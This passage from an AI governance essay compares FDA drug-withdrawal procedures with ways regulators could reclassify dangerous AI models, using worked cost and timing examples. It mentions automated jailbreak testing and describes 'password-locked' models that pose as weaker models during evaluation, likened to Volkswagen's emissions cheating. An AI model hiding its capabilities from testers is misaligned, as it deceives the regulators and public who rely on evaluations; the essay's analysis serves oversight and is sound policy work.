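The FDA is considering a similar trade-off for medical devices that use generative AI. According to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026), the agency may accept more uncertainty before a device is sold in return for closer monitoring afterwards. The idea appears in a discussion paper, and the agency hasn't committed to it.

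### 2. Require less evidence for a temporary step

The evidence a regulator needs should depend on what a mistake would cost. As a hypothetical example, suppose a model above the threshold would cause an expected $100 million of harm a month without extra safeguards. A filter that blocks answers on one dangerous subject would cost $8 million a month and prevent 80% of that harm. The full set of duties would cost $20 million a month and prevent all of the harm.

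Let *p* be the probability that the model really is above the threshold. The filter is worth imposing if

*p* × 80 > 8, or *p* > 10%.

Moving from the filter to the full duties costs another $12 million and prevents another $20 million of harm, so it is worthwhile only if

*p* × 20 > 12, or *p* > 60%.

A regulator could therefore justify the filter on evidence far too weak for a final decision. This lesson carries over better than any other because a developer can usually switch on a filter within days and switch it off again, whereas restricting a drug may deprive a patient of the only treatment that works.

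False alarms are the main difficulty. Riegler and colleagues ran 225 automated attacks on Claude Sonnet 4, and an AI judge scored 40% of them as successful. One of the researchers read those responses and found no usable harmful content in any of them. A regulator should not impose even a temporary measure because of one alarming score. It could ask a second tester to reproduce the result and check whether the model adds anything to what public tools already offer.

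After the Fable 5 restriction, Anthropic drafted a severity scale for cyber jailbreaks that uses the second comparison. A jailbreak scores zero if a public tool can produce an equivalent result in a reasonable time. Anthropic has an obvious interest in such a rule, but the comparison is useful if the baseline stays fixed. If regulators compared each model only with the newest public ones, the industry could pass a threshold through a series of small steps, without any single model adding much. OpenAI's threshold for biology avoids this by comparing models with the tools available in 2021.

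Temporary restrictions tend to last, as rosiglitazone's did for more than three years. An interim measure should end on a fixed date unless the regulator renews it and gives its reasons.

### 3. Make the developer answer credible evidence

Once the FDA has raised a serious doubt about a drug, the sponsor has to show that it still meets the standard. Placing the same burden on AI developers makes sense because they have the model, the older versions, the usage records and the computing power.

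However, a drug company has to prove that its drug does something, such as prolong survival, and a good trial can show that. An AI developer would have to prove that its model cannot do something, and no number of failed attempts to make the model do it can fully establish this. If the regulator applied this burden of proof literally, the developer would lose every case.

The lesson therefore carries over only in a narrower form, in which the developer should have to answer the evidence against its model. It could rerun the outside evaluator's test and show that the result does not hold up, or run a weaker model with the same scaffold to show that the scaffold accounts for most of the result. If it can do neither, it should accept the higher status. The regulator would need to publish beforehand what counts as an adequate answer, as the FDA did when it defined an adequate and well-controlled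 study.

Writing those rules will be hard, and the FDA faces the same problem with generative AI in medicine, where testing every possible input isn't practical. Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes the idea of assessing a device roughly as hospitals assess doctors. The device would first be tested on clinical knowledge and safe behaviour, and the company would then supply evidence of how the device performs in realistic conditions.

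### 4. Provide steps between no action and removal

The FDA can warn, relabel, require a study or restrict distribution before it tries to remove a drug. Without such steps, a regulator must choose between ignoring a problem and taking away a product that many people need. For an AI model, intermediate steps could include adding a filter for one subject, limiting access to verified users, restricting tools or token budgets, and returning to an earlier version.

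Public warnings, the mildest FDA measure, transfer badly to AI. A warning about a drug helps people at risk and their doctors avoid it, but would-be attackers would learn which model to use from a public warning that it gives real help with biological weapons. Regulators would have to share the details only with the developer, other testers and the companies that host the model. The AI Now Institute also says that doctors and insurers act as a second safeguard against bad drugs, while AI has no comparable group with professional duties to the people affected.

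The lesson of using intermediate steps short of withdrawal carries over to AI. A model offers more ways to limit a single danger than a pill does, since a developer can block one subject and leave the rest of the model alone. But intermediate steps can become a substitute for a decision, which is a reason to attach a review date to each one.

### 5. Do not leave the decisive test to the developer alone

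ChemoCentryx's reclassification of five patients shows what can happen when the company that profits from a result also controls the data. An AI developer doesn't need to alter data to benefit, because a weak test already favours it. Even an honest developer can miss abilities that outsiders would find.

Salvador proposes that the regulator have full access to the model, repeat a sample of the developer's experiments without telling the developer which ones, and build a private collection of its own tests. As a warning, he cites Volkswagen, which equipped 11 million diesel vehicles with software that reduced emissions during laboratory tests but not in normal driving. An employee eventually told regulators about it, against his supervisors' instructions. An AI developer could do something similar with a "password-locked" model, which imitates a weaker model unless the user supplies a password.

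The harder objection concerns honest developers. If finding a dangerous ability brings expensive duties, companies have a reason not to look very hard and to keep outside testers away. Let *L* be the cost of being reclassified, *d* the probability that outsiders would discover the ability anyway, and *F* the extra penalty for having tested inadequately. Ignoring the cost of the test itself, a developer that cares only about money gains from a thorough test if

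*L* < *d* × (*L* + *F*).

With an illustrative *L* of $100 million, the penalty would have to exceed $233 million if the chance of discovery is 30%, but only $25 million if it is 80%. The regulator could also go easier on developers that report a problem themselves. If self-reporting cut the cost of reclassification to $40 million, the required penalty at a 30% chance of discovery would fall to about $33 million.

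The objection holds for a system that relies on voluntary testing. It is much weaker when tests are compulsory, outsiders have good access and self-reporting earns lighter treatment. Repeated dealings with the regulator also weaken it, as they do for large drug companies, and AI developers would deal with their regulator far more often than those companies do.

This lesson carries over strongly, but independent testing requires expert staff. The Federal Aviation Administration employs more than 1,400 engineers, scientists and other experts to certify aircraft, according to Salvador, while only about 5% of people with AI doctorates work in government.

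### 6. Keep a route back

AI regulators will sometimes need to lift a restriction, as the FDA did for rosiglitazone, because capability estimates can fall, as METR's did in 2026.

Speed matters much more for AI models than for drugs. An analyst told Sky News Arabia that a model's technical life is six months. Under EU rules, a provider must wait six months before asking for a reassessment, which could use up all of that time and leave the right of appeal with little practical value.

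If developers could apply for reclassification at any time, they might flood the regulator with weak requests. Requiring each request to include a new test or identify a specific error would prevent most of these. With that requirement and a decision within weeks, the FDA lesson carries over to AI. It matters even for a model that is about to be retired, because the regulator will probably judge its successor partly by the same tests.

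### Where AI models differ from drugs

A regulator needs to know what it has classified. Carpenter explains that drug statistics depend on thousands of patients taking the same substance, whereas a developer may update a model every month. Other people can also adapt a model cheaply by training a small addition to it. If every variant counts as a new product, the regulator spreads its attention too thinly, but if few do, dangerous variants go unreviewed. Most practically, a finding would cover one identified version in a stated set-up. After an update, the developer would repeat a sample of the tests, and Salvador would allow the model to stay in use during this retesting.

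Under European guidance, someone who modifies a model generally takes on its provider's duties only if the modification uses more than about a third of the original training compute. Riegler and colleagues observe that a scaffold uses no training compute, so its builder can greatly increase a system's abilities without taking on any of those duties.

A second difference is that an AI model may have a dangerous capability that has not yet injured anyone. When a drug damages livers, doctors can define the damage, count the cases and estimate how many patients will need transplants. Nobody has a similar record for an AI-assisted biological attack. Carpenter recommends "speculative pathology", deliberately working out what could go wrong before it happens. He warns against assuming that the worst past event is the worst possible one, and also against imposing the strictest rule whenever somebody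 can imagine a horrific outcome. The lack of a record weakens the case for permanent measures more than the case for temporary ones, because waiting for victims would be a poor way to confirm a danger that could kill thousands of people at once.

Third, a general-purpose model has no indication. The FDA can weigh a drug's risks against its benefit for a particular disease, but the AI Now Institute notes that makers of general-purpose systems rarely make specific, testable claims. Regulators would struggle to add up the benefits of a model that people use for homework, programming and medical questions, so complete removal is hard to justify by FDA reasoning. A narrow safeguard gives the regulator the much smaller task of estimating what the blocked answers are worth, perhaps to virologists and vaccine developers.

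With AI, the people who bear the risk are also often not the users. A patient can discuss a drug's dangers with a doctor and accept them, but the victims of an attack planned with a model's help may never have used the model. Testimony from satisfied users, which Amgen offered for Tavneos, is therefore weak evidence that a model is safe enough. The AI Now Institute makes a related point about ordinary uses, in which employers, banks and police forces apply AI to people with less power than they have. Because the people at risk can't protect themselves by declining the product, regulators have reason to act earlier than the FDA usually does.

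The last difference is pace. A contested drug withdrawal can take years, while Sacks puts the time between new AI models at two months. That is a strong argument against an approval process that takes years. It is also a reason to use a shorter procedure for correcting a wrong finding, and to presume that a reclassified model's successors are also above the threshold unless tests show otherwise.

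Acting against one model also achieves less when rivals can soon match its abilities. Anthropic announced its restricted Mythos preview on 7 April 2026, and by 30 April the UK's AI Security Institute had reported that another developer's model performed about as well on expert cyber tasks, as Riegler and colleagues describe. A regulator that reclassifies one model should therefore test its closest rivals at the same time.

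### A January finding and a March contradiction

A hypothetical case can show how much the choice of procedure matters. Its dates, intervals and amounts are illustrative, except in the comparisons with real drug cases.

On 15 January, a developer reports that its new model is below the threshold for help with biological weapons and releases it as a hosted service. On 10 March (day 0), an outside evaluator using a better scaffold and a larger token budget reports that the same version is above the threshold.

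The ordinary route copies the FDA's standard withdrawal, so the finding stands until a final order. The expedited route copies the procedure for accelerated approvals. Under the third procedure, the finding expires after 90 days unless the regulator renews it. If it expires, the full safeguards take effect.

| Day | Ordinary route | Expedited route | Lapsing finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (10 March) | Regulator receives the report | Regulator receives the report | Regulator receives the report |
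| 6 (16 March) | Review continues | Regulator discusses the report with the developer | Developer applies for renewal |
| 21 (31 March) | Review continues | Review continues | Developer submits a new test and answers the report |
| 30 (9 April) | Review continues | Expert panel meets in public | Regulator checks both tests |
| 36 (15 April) | Review continues | Review continues | Finding expires; safeguards apply |
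| 45 (24 April) | Review continues | Regulator proposes reclassification | |
| 60 (9 May) | Regulator gives notice and offers a hearing | Public comments arrive | |
| 75 (24 May) | Developer prepares its reply | Comments close; developer appeals | |
| 90 (8 June) | Developer requests a hearing | Regulator answers the appeal | |
| 105 (23 June) | Developer prepares its data | Both sides meet | |
| 120 (8 July) | Developer submits its data | Decision; safeguards apply | |
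| 240 (5 November) | Hearing | | |
| 330 (3 February) | Final order; safeguards apply | | |

These schedules are optimistic. At the pace of the Pepaxto case, which took 231 days from notice to decision, the expedited route would end on day 276, in December. The ordinary route has no deadline. If the developer released a new model every two months, five would appear before the final order, and most users might have stopped using the model it covered.

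If the regulator can also impose a biology filter on day 7, after a second tester has reproduced the result, the outcome depends on whether the January finding was wrong.

| | Ordinary route | Expedited route | Lapsing finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding was wrong, no filter: days without extra safeguards | 330 | 120 | 36 |
| Finding was wrong, filter on day 7: days without any extra safeguard | 7 | 7 | 7 |
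| Finding was right, filter on day 7: days of needless filtering | 323 | 113 | 29 |

The filter removes most of the difference in risk between the three procedures. It also reduces the incentive to delay. A developer with a weak case would otherwise gain from every month of argument, as drug sponsors do. Once the filter is in place, a developer that believes in its finding wants a quick decision, and the ordinary route becomes the worst one for an honest developer. The final decision still matters because the filter lets some dangerous answers through.

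The lapsing finding looks best in the table partly because the outside report happened to arrive 36 days before the expiry date. If such reports arrived at random during a 90-day interval, the wait would average 45 days and could reach 90. That interval also requires about four reviews a year for every model, or about 80 for a regulator with 20 models. Tired reviewers may start renewing findings without much thought.

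The rule must also apply while an application is pending. If AI law copied the European provision that gave Translarna about 18 extra months, the developer's application on 16 March would preserve the finding indefinitely, and the third procedure would be as slow as the first. But a strict expiry would penalize a developer with a sound finding if the regulator did not finish in time. A reasonable compromise is to apply only the biology filter when the regulator's decision is late, and the full duties only when the developer has missed its own deadline or failed the retest.

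### The same case with open weights

If the developer had instead published the model's parameters on 15 January, people would have had 54 days to copy them by the time the outside report arrived. An order could make the developer take down its own files and perhaps make cloud companies that host the model add a filter. It could not reach copies on private computers, and anyone with a copy could post it again.

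If, for illustration, half of all downloads happen in the first 30 days, half of the rest in the next 30, and so on, then the share of downloads that have happened after *t* days is 1 − 0.5^(*t*/30).

| Event | Days after release | Share of downloads already made |
|---|---|---|
| Outside report | 54 | 71% |
| Interim order on day 7 | 61 | 76% |
| Finding lapses | 90 | 88% |
| Expedited decision | 174 | 98% |
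| Ordinary final order | 384 | Over 99.9% |

Even the fastest action comes after about three-quarters of a model's downloads, and a dangerous user needs only one copy. By then the procedure hardly matters, because provisional status, interim safeguards and intermediate steps all assume that someone can still change the product, and almost nobody can change copies that have already been downloaded. A reclassification could still prompt defensive work and govern the developer's next release.

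The useful safeguards for open-weight models have to come before release. Riegler and colleagues argue that a developer should do its elicitation testing before release if it will have no control over the model afterwards. Salvador adds that these tests should include further training, since users of open weights can do that themselves. The regulator could also require a wider margin below the threshold than it would for a hosted model.

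Another option is to offer a model as a hosted service for a trial period before publishing its parameters. With a 90-day trial, the developer would have planned publication for 15 April, 36 days after the outside report of 10 March, and could still have cancelled it when the report arrived.

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) examines whom this delay harms. Restricting a model delays only people who have no other route to a similar ability. Capable attackers may steal the parameters, copy a hosted model's behaviour or use a foreign alternative, while defenders with small budgets have to wait. In the baseline of Commey's model, such attackers take 1.05 years on average to find a substitute, and defenders take 1.43. After one year, 61% of the attackers would have one, compared with 50% of the defenders. These values are assumed, and Commey stresses that release is not necessarily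 the better choice just because attackers find substitutes faster. Casual criminals who could not find a substitute may gain most from open weights, and nobody can recall the weights once they are published.

A trial period helps more if selected defenders use it to prepare. They gain a real head start only if they finish before capable attackers find a substitute and before the parameters become public. If defenders finish at rate *μ*, attackers find substitutes at rate *λ*, and the period lasts *τ* years, Commey's assumptions give a probability of

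*μ* ÷ (*μ* + *λ*) × (1 − e^(−(*μ* + *λ*)*τ*)).

With the baseline *λ* of 0.95 and an illustrative *μ* of 4, meaning defenders take three months on average, a three-month period gives them a 57% chance of finishing first, and six months raises it to 74%. The calculation fits cyberattacks better than biological ones, because a software company can often fix a flaw in days, while a new vaccine takes far longer to develop and distribute. For the model in this example, the stronger reason for a trial period is that it leaves time to disprove the January finding.
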